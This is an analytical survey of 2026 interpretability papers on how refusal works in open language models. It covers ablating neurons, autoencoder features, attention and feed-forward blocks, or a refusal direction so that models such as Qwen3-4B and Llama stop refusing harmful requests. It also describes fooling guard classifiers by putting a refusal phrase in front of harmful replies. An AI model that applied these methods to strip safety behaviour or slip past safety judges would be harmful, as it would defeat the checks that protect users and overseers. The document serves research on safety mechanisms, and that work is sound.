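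### Perturbation probing

Liu and colleagues rank neurons by comparing a harmful prompt with a slightly altered copy. They call the method perturbation probing, and it works as follows:

1. Choose the opening tokens that stand for refusal and compliance, which fixes the direction d of the logit gap. For each neuron, compute the structural coupling cₙ = d·wₙ, where wₙ is the vector that the neuron writes into the residual stream. This requires only the model's weights.
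2. Run the model on a harmful prompt and record every neuron's activation aₙ.
3. Run it on a copy in which some letters of the harm-related words have swapped places. A person can still read the words, but the model receives different tokens. Record the new activations ãₙ and compute the activation response Δaₙ = ãₙ − aₙ.
4. Multiply the two numbers to get the signed importance, Iₙ = cₙΔaₙ.
5. Combine the scores from all prompts, rank the neurons by the size of the result, and keep the top 50.

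The product cₙΔaₙ approximates how much neuron n contributes to the change in the gap, since ΔF ≈ ΣcₙΔaₙ. Both factors matter, as a toy case with three neurons shows.

| Neuron | Coupling c | Response Δa | Importance I | Rank by response | Rank by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0.01 | −10 | −0.1 | 1 | 3 |

Together the three neurons lower the gap by 1.4. Neuron C responds five times as strongly as A but is only a tenth as important, because its output has almost no component along d. Neuron B can support refusal despite its negative coupling, because its activation is also negative. If that activation rises from −1 to 0, B's contribution to the gap falls from 0.3 to zero.

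*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a real counterpart to neuron C, a feature linked to apologetic wording that was active on 97% of refusals. Strengthening this feature never made a reply open with an apology, even at doses where a different feature had its full effect on the opening.

The importance score also has limits. It depends on how far an activation moves when the spelling changes, whereas ablation removes the whole activation. If neuron A's activation falls from 6 to 4, its importance is −1, but setting the activation to zero would lower the gap by 3. A neuron whose activation doesn't change with the spelling scores zero, however much it contributes to refusal. The coupling also counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so the ranking favours late layers and would miss a part like Frank's gate.

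Liu and colleagues combine the prompts by taking a root mean square, which is never negative, and then rank the neurons by size. The sign of the coupling therefore doesn't affect the ranking, despite the name "signed importance". They use the sign afterwards to label the neurons. Of the 50 they selected in Qwen3-4B, 22 have positive coupling (the "gatekeepers") and 28 have negative coupling (the "amplifiers").

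### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

A ranking only suggests which neurons matter, so Liu and colleagues follow it with three causal tests. They ablate the chosen neurons on harmful prompts, patch the neurons' activations from harmful prompts into benign ones, and run a restoration test, which uses the altered prompt but restores the neurons' activations from the original.

| Intervention in Qwen3-4B | Result |
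|---|---|
| Ablating the 50 neurons, 16 prompts used to find them | Gap falls by 64% |
| Ablating the 50 neurons, 200 HarmBench prompts | Gap falls by 56.6% |
| Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers | Gap changes by 0.2% |
| Ablating 50 random neurons from early layers | Gap falls by 0.7% |
| Patching from harmful to benign prompts | Accounts for 89.5% of the gap |
| Restoring original activations on altered prompts | Recovers 107.7% of the gap |

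The 50 neurons make up 0.014% of the total, and the random controls show that removing an arbitrary set of 50 does not have the same effect. Patching also made the model refuse all six benign prompts tested. Restoration slightly exceeds 100%, so these neurons appear to account for the whole effect of the altered spelling. Removing them still leaves 36 to 43% of the gap, so they carry only part of the refusal signal.

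Larger sets bring diminishing returns. On the HarmBench prompts, ablating 20 neurons lowered the gap by 39.7%, 100 neurons by 64.3% and 200 neurons by 71.3%. Each neuron between the 20th and the 50th removed about 0.6% of the gap on average, and each one between the 100th and the 200th only 0.07%. Liu and colleagues chose 50 because the effect levels off at around 37 neurons, although the average gap has not reached zero at 50. In a separate analysis of the 16 prompts, which used a slightly different version of the gap, reversing the sign took a set of 1,000 neurons. Many individual replies change with far fewer.

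Adding up the neurons' separate contributions predicted these effects well in Qwen3-4B and less well in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen3-4B, the measured change in d·h for the top 50 neurons was within 3.7% of the sum. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablation had 11% more effect than the sum at 50 neurons and 37% more at 1,000, by which point about half of the replies had degraded.

The 50 "safety neurons" are the ones that matter most for particular opening words on a particular mix of prompts, and the selection changes when either does. It is stable across random halves of the same prompts, which produced sets with 47 of 50 neurons in common. When the prompts were altered in three different ways, any two of the resulting sets shared only 31 to 36 neurons. Expanding the list of refusal tokens from one to three kept 54% of the neurons, and switching to an entirely different refusal token kept about 30%. With prompts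 about suicide, two thirds of the set stayed the same, but the neuron that ranked first for harmful requests in general dropped below 500th place.

They are concentrated in the last fifth of the layers, which supports that reading. Arditi and colleagues left those layers out of their search to avoid directions tied to a single word.

### Conflicting results for ten neurons

Liu and colleagues report two very different results for ablating ten neurons in Qwen3-4B and do not reconcile them. On the 200 HarmBench prompts, the ablation lowered the gap by 1.8% (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.3%). In a comparison with gradient methods, it lowered the gap by 56.2%.

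Different prompts could explain part of the difference, but they would have to matter a great deal for the first ten neurons and very little for the first 50, where the two analyses nearly agree (drops of 56.6% and 61.2%). The paper also reports that the effect per neuron peaked at 7% with two neurons, a drop of about 14% for the pair. For ten neurons to achieve only 1.8% on similar prompts, the next eight would have to cancel most of the effect of the first two. The two analyses could instead have ordered the neurons differently, so that the first ten differed while the first 50 were largely the same. Testing one fixed list of neurons on both sets of prompts would settle the question.

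The conflict affects how the method compares with gradient methods, which estimate a neuron's importance from how quickly the gap changes with its activation. The best gradient method lowered the gap by 40.7% with ten neurons, which is worse than 56.2% but far better than 1.8%. Until someone explains the difference, the evidence supports a claim about 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B but not about ten.

Even at 50 neurons, perturbation probing did not always find the most effective set. In four of the six models compared, integrated gradients found a set of the same size that lowered the gap further. This method averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one. In Llama-3.2-3B, its set lowered the gap by 49.4%, compared with 33.7% for the set from perturbation probing.

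### Ranking neurons by their average response

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) used a simpler criterion, without the coupling, in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*. They ran models on harmful and benign prompts and recorded each FFN neuron's activation at the last token. For each neuron, they took the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of prompt, much as Arditi and colleagues did for the residual stream. They kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest absolute difference, after excluding neurons that were among the most active on at least 80% of varied prompts. In a model the size of Qwen3-4B, 0.1% is about 350 neurons, seven times as many as Liu and colleagues used.

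In the toy case, this kind of criterion would pick neuron C first. Liu and colleagues found that ranking by response alone worked so badly that 50 neurons chosen this way had less effect than ten. Herring and colleagues still obtained large effects in eight instruction-tuned models. A larger set may include enough strongly coupled neurons to produce a large effect, along with many that do nothing.

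They ran the search once with 100 prompts of each kind and once with a smaller set, and tested the results on harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, judged by keywords.

| Model | Larger search: before | After | Smaller search: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 | 34 | 43.4 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 47 | 57.6 | 26.3 |
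| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 34 | 88.9 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 | 18 | 72.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93 | 12 | 97.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 58 | 92.9 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 2 | 82.8 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 8 | 65.7 | 5.1 |

Refusals fell in every model, but with the larger search they fell by only 44% in Llama-3.2-3B and 36% in Qwen2.5-3B, short of the "over 50%" that the paper claims for all the architectures it tested.

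A more serious problem is that the "before" columns differ between the two runs. They show the refusal rate of the unmodified model, which cannot depend on which neurons are selected later. The number of prompts used in the search therefore cannot explain the difference, as Herring and colleagues suggest it does. Something else must have differed between the runs, such as how the models generated replies or how the keywords were applied. The drop within each run is still informative, but the runs cannot be usefully compared with each other.

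Counting refusal keywords also overstates the change. On StrongREJECT, a rubric that another language model uses to rate how harmful each reply is, scores rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models. Many replies evidently lost their refusal phrases without becoming much more useful for causing harm.

With the neurons ablated, the models still wrote fluently and lost no more than one percentage point on MMLU. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream at full strength made six of the eight models highly repetitive, but at moderate strengths it reduced refusals about as much as ablating the neurons did. The comparison at full strength therefore shows the harm from steering too strongly more than any advantage of measuring a perturbation by its number of neurons instead of its length.

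### Features that take over after ablation

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by approximating each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, h ≈ Σzₖdₖ, where zₖ is the strength of feature k and most strengths are zero. Removing a set of features S then means subtracting their part of the sum:

h̃ = h − Σ zₖdₖ, over the features k in S

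In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to search for features whose removal breaks refusal. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with the features in each layer most closely aligned with the difference-in-means refusal direction, then added more until ablating the set produced an answer that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful.

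They then pruned the pool in random blocks of five features. They stopped ablating each block and discarded it if the probability of opening with "I" changed by no more than a set proportion. To reduce the influence of chance, they repeated this with three random seeds and kept only the features that survived every time.

This left 110 distinct features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. These totals cover all the prompts, so they don't show how many features must be ablated to flip any one refusal. Ablating the selected features produced harmful answers to 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Before ablation, Llama had given 71 harmful answers and Gemma had given 4, if the paper's figures are counts, as they appear to be. Ablating equal numbers of randomly chosen active features broke no refusals in Llama and only five in Gemma.

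Many of the features that seemed necessary were inactive on the prompts concerned, 77 of them in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. When Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, the number of successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though subtracting a feature whose strength is zero should change nothing. They attribute this to the inactive features becoming active and compensating when the others are ablated. Earlier work on self-repair in language models called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

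For example, suppose feature A adds 8 to the gap and everything else together subtracts 2, so the gap is 6. Feature B is inactive while A is active but adds 5 when A is removed.

| Ablated features | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 6 |
| A and B | −2 |

When each feature is tested alone, B seems irrelevant and A seems to account for half the gap. Only testing them together shows that A contributes 8 and that both features must be removed. A ranking based on the unmodified model would give B a score of zero.

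It is less clear what the backup features in these models represent. In Llama, 74% of them became active on the tokens that surround the conversation, and almost all of those fired on the marker at the start of the text. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations at the first token cannot depend on the request that follows. Features that fire there therefore cannot be a second detector of harm. They may add a constant push towards refusal, or reflect a disturbance that the ablation caused.

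Prakash and colleagues tested this by forcing the features to be active at the first token while the models answered harmless questions. Gemma began to describe the subject as harmful, and refused when the features were activated more strongly, which supports the idea that they push the model towards refusal. Llama produced only scattered instances of "no".

Prakash and colleagues looked for further features that interact with the first set by fitting a factorization machine, a model that predicts an outcome from individual features and pairs of features. This enlarged the sets to 556 features in Llama and 2,702 in Gemma, but the success rates fell to 57% and 31%. Features chosen with a purely linear model did much worse in Llama, breaking refusal on only 101 prompts. They take this as evidence that refusal features interact nonlinearly. The silent features are stronger evidence of interaction,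 because this comparison was uneven. They chose the interacting features for their similarity to features already known to matter, but chose the linear ones by weight alone.

The feature counts also depend on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A different autoencoder could therefore yield a different set of features, and perhaps a different count, for the same model.

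### Whole blocks and single coordinates

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, count much larger units: whole attention and FFN blocks. They first found the layer where removing the refusal direction r from the residual stream was most effective. They then asked which blocks before that layer needed r removed from their outputs to reproduce the effect.

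They started by editing every block, then dropped blocks from the edit one at a time. In the first stage, they dropped whichever block's removal least changed the amount of r remaining at the chosen layer, and stopped before losing more than 5% of the reduction in r. In the second, they generated replies, judged them with a safety classifier, and kept dropping blocks until any further removal would have lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points.

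| Model | Share of earlier parts edited | Effect relative to editing the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 90.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | 28.6% | 100.5% |

At the start of the second stage, dropping any single block caused almost no loss, but by the end it could cause a substantial one. An experimenter who tested the blocks one by one at the start would have concluded that none of them mattered.

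The smaller edit also did less damage. In Phi-4-mini, editing every earlier block lowered the MMLU score by 22.4 points, while editing only some coordinates of the selected blocks lowered it by 2.0. Much of the damage from the full edit therefore came from changing blocks and coordinates that did not need to change to break refusal.

Siu and colleagues also tried keeping only the largest coordinates of r, enough to account for about 95% of its squared length. This took 51 to 54% of the coordinates and preserved most of the effect. They interpret this result as a sign that refusal occupies a privileged part of the residual stream.

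That interpretation is doubtful, because a random direction would give nearly the same figure. If a vector's coordinates follow a bell curve, the largest 55% of them account for 95% of its squared length, and Siu and colleagues describe the coordinates of r as roughly bell-shaped. As a control, they rotated r at random, and steering with the largest coordinates of the rotated vector hardly worked. But a randomly rotated vector is almost perpendicular to r, so removing it would probably have failed even with every coordinate included. The evidence for sparsity is stronger for the blocks than for the coordinates.

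### Why a small set need not be the mechanism

The four searches use different units and different definitions of success, so their set sizes are not directly comparable.

| Search | Unit | Criterion | Set size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | FFN neuron | Coupling times response to an altered prompt | 50 neurons (0.014%) | Gap falls by 57–64% in Qwen3-4B |
| Herring and colleagues | FFN neuron | Difference between harmful and benign averages | 0.1% of neurons | Refusal phrases fall by 36–98% with the larger search |
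| Prakash and colleagues | Autoencoder feature | Alignment with the refusal direction, then effect on the opening "I" | 110 and 2,538 features over all prompts | Harmful answers to 70% and 33% of prompts |
| Siu and colleagues | Attention or FFN block | Effect on the refusal direction, then on harmful answers | 28–48% of earlier parts | 88–101% of the effect of editing the residual stream |

Reported sets made up only of neurons range in size from one neuron, in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026), to about 5% of all neurons, in earlier work that the paper cites.

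Such a range is possible because removing a set can break refusal even if other sets would also work and the set is only part of what produces refusal. Suppose ten neurons each add 2 to the gap and everything else adds −14, so the gap is 6. Removing any four of the neurons makes it −2, and there are 210 such sets of four. Each set accounts for only 8 of the 20 units that support refusal, and a search that reported one set would leave out the other six neurons.

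Siu and colleagues measured some of this freedom. At more than half of the steps in their second stage, at least two blocks were practically tied for removal. When they broke the ties at random, 8 to 12 blocks appeared in every version of a model's set, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. Success rates varied by less than three points across the versions of a model's set. The selected blocks account for only 50 to 63% of r, and the discarded ones supply the rest.

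The stopping rule matters more than the ties. Siu and colleagues state that success stays within about five percentage points across all the thresholds they tried, but in their own results, the loosest setting of the first stage lowered success from 89% to 69% in Qwen3-4B and from 92% to 74% in Phi-4-mini.

Two of the searches cover the same model, Qwen3-4B, but their sets do not overlap. The blocks that Siu and colleagues selected are all in the first 19 of its 36 layers, while the neurons that Liu and colleagues selected are concentrated in the last fifth. The most likely explanation is that the earlier blocks assemble the refusal signal and the later neurons turn it into words. Consistent with this, editing the early blocks usually produced harmful answers, while ablating the late neurons almost never did.

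Editing everything outside a set is a better test of whether the set is the whole mechanism. Siu and colleagues did this with the blocks they had discarded. The edits broke refusal only 1.6% of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, so in those models the selected blocks could maintain refusal almost on their own. The success rate was 17.8% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B.

Siu and colleagues interpret the higher figures as a sign that refusal is stored redundantly. But the argument about the cone of directions also applies here. If each group of blocks were a complete barrier, editing only one group would not break refusal. In Qwen3-4B, editing either group broke some refusals, so the suppression view fits those requests better.

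## What the model says once the refusal is gone

Researchers who report "breaking" a refusal may mean any of three things. The refusal phrase may disappear while the reply still declines in other words. The model may engage with the topic without helping, for instance by warning about the law or starting a story. Or it may give the harmful help the user asked for, which is called harmful compliance. These outcomes have different implications for whether refusal is a wall or a filter.

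| Reply after the perturbation | On the barrier view | On the suppression view |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in other words | The perturbation missed the barrier and changed only the wording | The perturbation removed a small part of the signal |
| Warning, hedging or partial help | Unexpected, unless a second barrier stands behind the first | Expected, because a weakened signal still has some effect |
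| Competent harmful help | Expected once the barrier is gone | Expected only if the perturbation removed most of the signal |
| Garbled text | No evidence either way | No evidence either way |

### What 520 replies contained

Liu and colleagues ablated their 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B and collected its replies to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. Most of the requests that had previously received formulaic refusals now received a different kind of reply.

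| New category | Replies | Share of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about harm, without help | 296 | 57% |
| Unclear | 96 | 18% |
| Compliance | 3 | 0.6% |

The paper reports that 80% of replies changed format, but these three groups add up to 395, or 76%. The three compliant replies were all about cybersecurity and included disclaimers about illegality. The paper quotes one of them, and the quoted part is a warning, so even three may be too high.

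In the paper's examples, the unmodified model also gives these warnings. Its replies first state that it is unable to assist, then that the act is illegal and unethical. The ablated model omits the first statement and expands on the second, leaving the rest of the refusal largely intact.

The unclear replies are harder to interpret. Some began with a title and the first lines of a story or an article before changing course, and Liu and colleagues consider this group more worrying than the warnings. If the user asked for a misleading article, a reply that begins one may already be partly compliant. Counting every unclear reply as harmful would raise the harmful total from 3 to 99, or 19%. The true figure is probably well below that, but the labels are not enough to determine it.

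The labels also depend on small differences in wording. Seven replies to prompts about suicide count as improved because "I am unable to" became "I cannot", which changed their label from unclear to refusal. In other examples, a reply that opens with "I'm unable to assist" already counts as a refusal.

### Twelve of fourteen "flips to compliance"

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the AdvBench figures. Liu and colleagues ablated 50 neurons and tested the model on the 16 harmful prompts they had used to find those neurons. The unmodified model refused 14 of the prompts, and they report that the ablation made it comply with 12 of those, or 86%, compared with 0.6% on AdvBench.

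The choice of prompts can explain only a little of this. An ablation should work somewhat better on the prompts used to select the neurons, but this one lowered the logit gap almost as much on 200 other prompts. Chance is an even less likely explanation, because if the true rate of harmful help were 3 in 520, two or more such replies among 14 would occur only about 3 times in 1,000.

Reply length matters more. In the smaller test, the model generated 60 tokens, or roughly 45 words, which is enough for an opening and a sentence or two of warning but often too little to show whether usable instructions would follow.

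The labels probably account for most of the difference. The smaller test labels every response as either refusal or compliance, even a warning without the refusal formula. If such warnings count as compliance, the matching AdvBench figure is 76%. At that rate, we would expect 10 or 11 of 14 prompts to flip, and 12 or more would flip about 30% of the time.

The logit gap supports this reading. In the smaller test, the ablation cut the average gap by only about half, so refusal openers still outscored compliance openers on average. But 12 replies changed. Warnings could produce this pattern because many of them open with the name of the act, which is on neither list of openers. For example, the refusal opener might have a logit of 20, the name of the act 15 and the compliance opener 4. If the ablation lowers the refusal opener to 12, the gap falls from 16 to 8 and still predicts a refusal,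 but the reply opens with the name of the act.

The two results therefore agree if both count changed openings, but conflict if "compliance" means harmful help in both. The paper does not define "compliance" for the smaller test, so the first reading is an inference. Applying the AdvBench labels to the 12 replies would test it. Without that check, 12 out of 14 is weak evidence that these neurons are a wall in front of a model ready to help.

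### Three regimes

Liu and colleagues interpret the replies as coming from three sources of safety behaviour, which they call regimes:

- With up to about 50 neurons ablated, the model gives formulaic refusals.
- With about 50 to 200 ablated, it warns about harm without the formula.
- With more than 200 ablated, it uses factual knowledge to argue against the harmful premise.

They tested these regimes to different extents. The evidence for the first includes the 520 labelled replies. For the second, they report that warnings survived the ablation of 500 neurons, which seems to conflict with an upper limit of 200 unless warnings and factual objections overlap. They call the third indestructible under all the conditions they tested, but give no comparable counts for it or the second.

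The meaning of "compliance" is also ambiguous when more neurons are ablated. With 1,000 neurons ablated, all 14 refusals flipped and the average gap changed sign. The later regimes had broken down if those replies contained harmful help, but not if they were warnings and objections.

Even on the second reading, "indestructible" applies to only one kind of perturbation. Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons by their influence on the opening words, so removing more of them mostly tests whether those words matter. They attribute the other two regimes to attention and to information that the residual stream carries past the FFN blocks, but the fact that these regimes survive an FFN ablation does not show which other parts are responsible for them.

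The persistence of warnings counts against the simplest barrier view, in which these 50 neurons are the whole barrier, because removing it should have produced help. The edit could instead have removed the model's ability to help, but another experiment on Qwen3-4B makes that unlikely. When Siu and colleagues edited blocks in the earlier layers, the same model usually gave harmful answers. So something other than the 50 neurons was preventing help. It could be the rest of a graded signal or a second barrier, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

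### When the opening contradicts the answer

A response can open with a false claim even when the model can still produce the correct fact. One example involves sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller Alibaba model, to confirm that London is the capital of France. The unmodified model disagreed and named Paris. With ten neurons ablated, it first agreed, then placed London in the United Kingdom, and finally named Paris as the capital of France.

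They tracked the difference between the logits of "No" and "Yes" through the ablated reply. It was −4.55 at position 4 and +4.02 at position 7, compared with +1.24 in the unmodified model. They conclude that removing the trained template released a correction learned in pretraining. The reply shows that the knowledge survived, but the numbers add little, because neither "No" nor "Yes" is a natural next word in the middle of a sentence, and each logit depends on what the model has already written.

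It is also unclear how typical the example is. Ablating ten neurons in this model lowered the rate of correction from 51.5% to zero on 200 TruthfulQA prompts with false premises. If whole replies were scored, self-corrections like the one about Paris must be rare, but if only the openings were, some replies may have given the right answer later.

A test with 30 factual questions gives broader evidence that the knowledge survives. After the model answered each question correctly, the user challenged the answer. The unmodified model dropped its correct answer on 36.7% of the questions, but with 20 neurons ablated it kept the correct answer on all of them.

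A model can encode the fact that an act is illegal and still help with it, so the survival of that information after ablation does not by itself explain why Qwen3-4B continued to warn users. Some tendency to act on the information must also have survived.

A perturbation can also change the wording of a refusal while the model continues to refuse. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B ten prompts asking about its hidden instructions and added the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests at a middle layer. Words and phrases about danger rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions of the same length. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its stated reason became that an answer could cause harm. The list of danger phrases includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase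 reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm.

A refusal phrase spans several tokens, and different neurons may matter for each. Liu and colleagues selected separate sets of neurons for the first four tokens of "I can't provide" in Llama-3.1-8B. When they ablated the set for "I", the model complied with none of 16 prompts. When they ablated the set for the "'t" in "can't", it complied with 14. Without that token the reply begins "I can", which leads naturally into helping, although the count doesn't measure how much help the model gave. Ablating all four sets together produced compliance on only one prompt. If each set were simply part of a barrier, removing more of them should not have restored refusal. Perhaps the larger ablation led the model to use different wording, so the missing "'t" no longer mattered.

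### Why removing a direction goes further

Removing a direction from the residual stream, as Arditi and colleagues did, often makes the model give real help with harmful requests, but ablating the 50 neurons almost never does. The two interventions differ in which layers they affect and in how the researchers chose what to remove. Both apply at every token position, so the number of positions does not explain the different results.

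The 50 neurons are mostly in the last layers and mainly affect the opening words. Ablating them leaves the result of earlier processing in the residual stream, and the remaining late components can still use that result to produce a warning. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, so no later component could use the signal along it at any point in the response.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the refusal signal from earlier layers is u = 6, and the late neurons, which are active only when that signal is present, contribute n = 8. The reply opens with a refusal if u + n > 10, and continues with a warning instead of help if u > 2.

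| Intervention | u + n − 10 | u − 2 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | Refusal, then a warning |
| Remove the late neurons | −4 | 4 | Warning without the refusal |
| Remove u, so that n is also 0 | −10 | −2 | Harmful help |

In this example, the late neurons decide how the reply opens but have no influence on whether help follows.

Khindkar and Povarova found some support for this account in Gemma-2-9B. They ablated 250 autoencoder features aligned with harmful requests, at either a middle or a late layer. A language model then judged the replies to 20 harmful prompts.

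| Ablated layer | Explicit refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Late | 15 | 3 | 2 |

The late ablation turned some first-person refusals into impersonal warnings, as it did in Qwen3-4B. The middle ablation produced more replies with neither a refusal nor a deflection. These differences are only two or three replies, so they suggest a pattern but don't establish it.

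A model seems able to stop refusing a harmful request while still representing what is wrong with it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes removing a refusal direction at one layer in three models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo, from 100% to zero in Qwen and from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. Linear classifiers could still identify moral content from the activations with perfect accuracy. Because their accuracy was 100% both before and after the removal, they could have missed a partial loss of this information, and the model may not use the information that the classifiers detect.

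Ablating neurons can also produce more than warnings. Herring and colleagues describe their ablated models' replies as coherent and useful, and conclude that refusal is a gate on an otherwise capable model, which is close to the barrier view. In their main example, a request about picking a lock, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave a guide, but a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave only a partial answer.

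The paper reports average rises in harmfulness scores of 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen, but it is unclear whether these are relative changes or rises of 0.06 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so we can't tell how much help the models gave. A rise of 0.31 would mean substantial harmful help from some models, while a relative rise from a low starting score could mean very little. The ablation also covered a larger share of the neurons than Liu and colleagues' did, and used a different criterion to choose them, so both results can be right.

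### Mistakes in counting compliance

Searching for stock phrases takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. Khindkar and Povarova found this with requests for the model's hidden instructions. After they ablated the relevant features at the middle layer, the refusal rate measured by a phrase-based classifier fell from 100% to 35%. When a language model judged the same kind of reply, explicit refusals fell only from 65% to 40%, while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Compliance rose by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the model disclosed little more than before even though its wording had changed a great deal.

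Garbled text can make the count of flipped refusals too high or too low. Of 12 refusals by Llama-3.2-3B, Liu and colleagues counted 5 that flipped when they ablated 50 neurons and all 12 when they ablated 1,000. About half of the replies with 1,000 neurons ablated were degraded, so the number of coherent flips may hardly have increased. When Herring and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-72B at full strength, their keyword classifier marked 98% of the replies as refusals, up from 66% without steering, because it misclassified broken text. Their measure of text quality counts only repeated word sequences, so it would miss nonsense without repetition.

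A judge model can take a reply's content into account, but refusal phrases may still affect its verdict. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless, by inserting a short refusal into harmful replies without changing the harmful content. For WildGuard, at least one of three refusals placed at the start changed the verdict to harmless on 37.7% of 282 harmful replies. Three control sentences, one of which mentioned safety considerations, did so on only 0.7%.

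Training data probably contributes to this weakness. In WildGuard's training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", so the guard could learn to rely on the phrase alone. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies changed their verdicts on only about 5% of the harmful replies, close to their rates for the control sentences.

This error could distort comparisons between perturbations. If one perturbation leaves "I cannot fulfill your request" in front of harmful instructions and another removes it, a guard may judge only the second reply harmful, even though both give the same help. Warnings without a first-person refusal may be less misleading, since the control sentence about safety had little effect on WildGuard. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 and the HarmBench classifier, which Feng and colleagues did not test, so the size of the error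 in Arditi and colleagues' results is unknown.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, studied the reverse intervention, changing a model's activations so that it refuses requests it had answered. They collected 400 harmful answers from eight open models and checked each by hand. In one answer, the model warns that the act is dangerous and illegal but still gives instructions, which shows why a disclaimer does not make a reply safe.

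They also used a language model to help write 19 harmful variants of each harmful prompt and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or key words. They then tested four steering methods that add refusal. One method, which steers only when the activations match a chosen pattern, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by just 0.07 points. But the share of these harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%.

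These refusal labels come from WildGuard. They matched those of the majority of human annotators on 92.6% of 202 replies, so they seem adequate for ordinary replies, although inserted refusals can cause labeling errors.

Arditi and colleagues and Herring and colleagues both cite nearly unchanged MMLU scores as a sign that removing refusal did little other damage. But a broad test of knowledge can miss damage to the subjects that a model refuses to discuss. Harmless questions with the same vocabulary and structure as the harmful requests would be a better check.

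## Opposition circuits and routing circuits

Ablating 50 neurons changes how Qwen3-4B words its refusals, but ablating 50 neurons chosen by the same method does not affect several of the model's other behaviours. Liu and colleagues explain this by sorting behaviours into two classes, depending on whether later training worked against something learned in pretraining.

An opposition circuit counteracts a default that the model learned in pretraining, such as complying with requests or agreeing with the user, and that later training taught it not to follow. The default travels along the residual stream, and a small set of FFN neurons near the output writes a signal against it. Ablating these neurons should restore the default.

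A routing circuit controls a behaviour that later training did not oppose, such as choosing which language to answer in. Attention heads in many places carry that decision, and the neurons that the search finds only respond to it. Their activations change a lot when the prompt changes, but they write almost nothing along the direction that decides the behaviour, so ablating them does not change the behaviour.

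An opposition circuit is a version of the suppression view, since a learned signal competes with a tendency that is still present. But Liu and colleagues also call the neurons "the only source of the opposing signal", which describes something closer to a barrier. Their figures don't support that phrase, because 36 to 43% of the refusal gap remained in Qwen3-4B after the ablation.

### The FFN/Skip ratio

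To predict which class a behaviour belongs to before ablating anything, Liu and colleagues compute the FFN/Skip ratio:

FFN/Skip = |d·f| / |d·h|

Here h is the residual stream entering the last layer, f is what the last feed-forward block adds to it, and d is the direction of the behaviour's logit gap. "Skip" is the residual stream's path around the block. A ratio above 0.3 indicates an opposition circuit, and a ratio below 0.2 indicates a routing circuit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these thresholds after seeing the data.

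With d = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1) as before, d·h = 10. If the block adds f = (1, 0.5), then d·f = 5 and the ratio is 0.5. The table compares this with other cases, leaving out the last attention block and any constant term.

| d·h | d·f | Ratio | Class | Sum | Sum without the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | Opposition | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | −5 | 0.5 | Opposition | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Routing | 11 | 10 |
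| 1 | 5 | 5 | Opposition | 6 | 1 |

The first two cases have the same ratio because the formula ignores signs, but removing the block lowers the sum in one case and doubles it in the other. The last case shows that the ratio can be large just because the residual stream carries little of the signal when it reaches the last layer.

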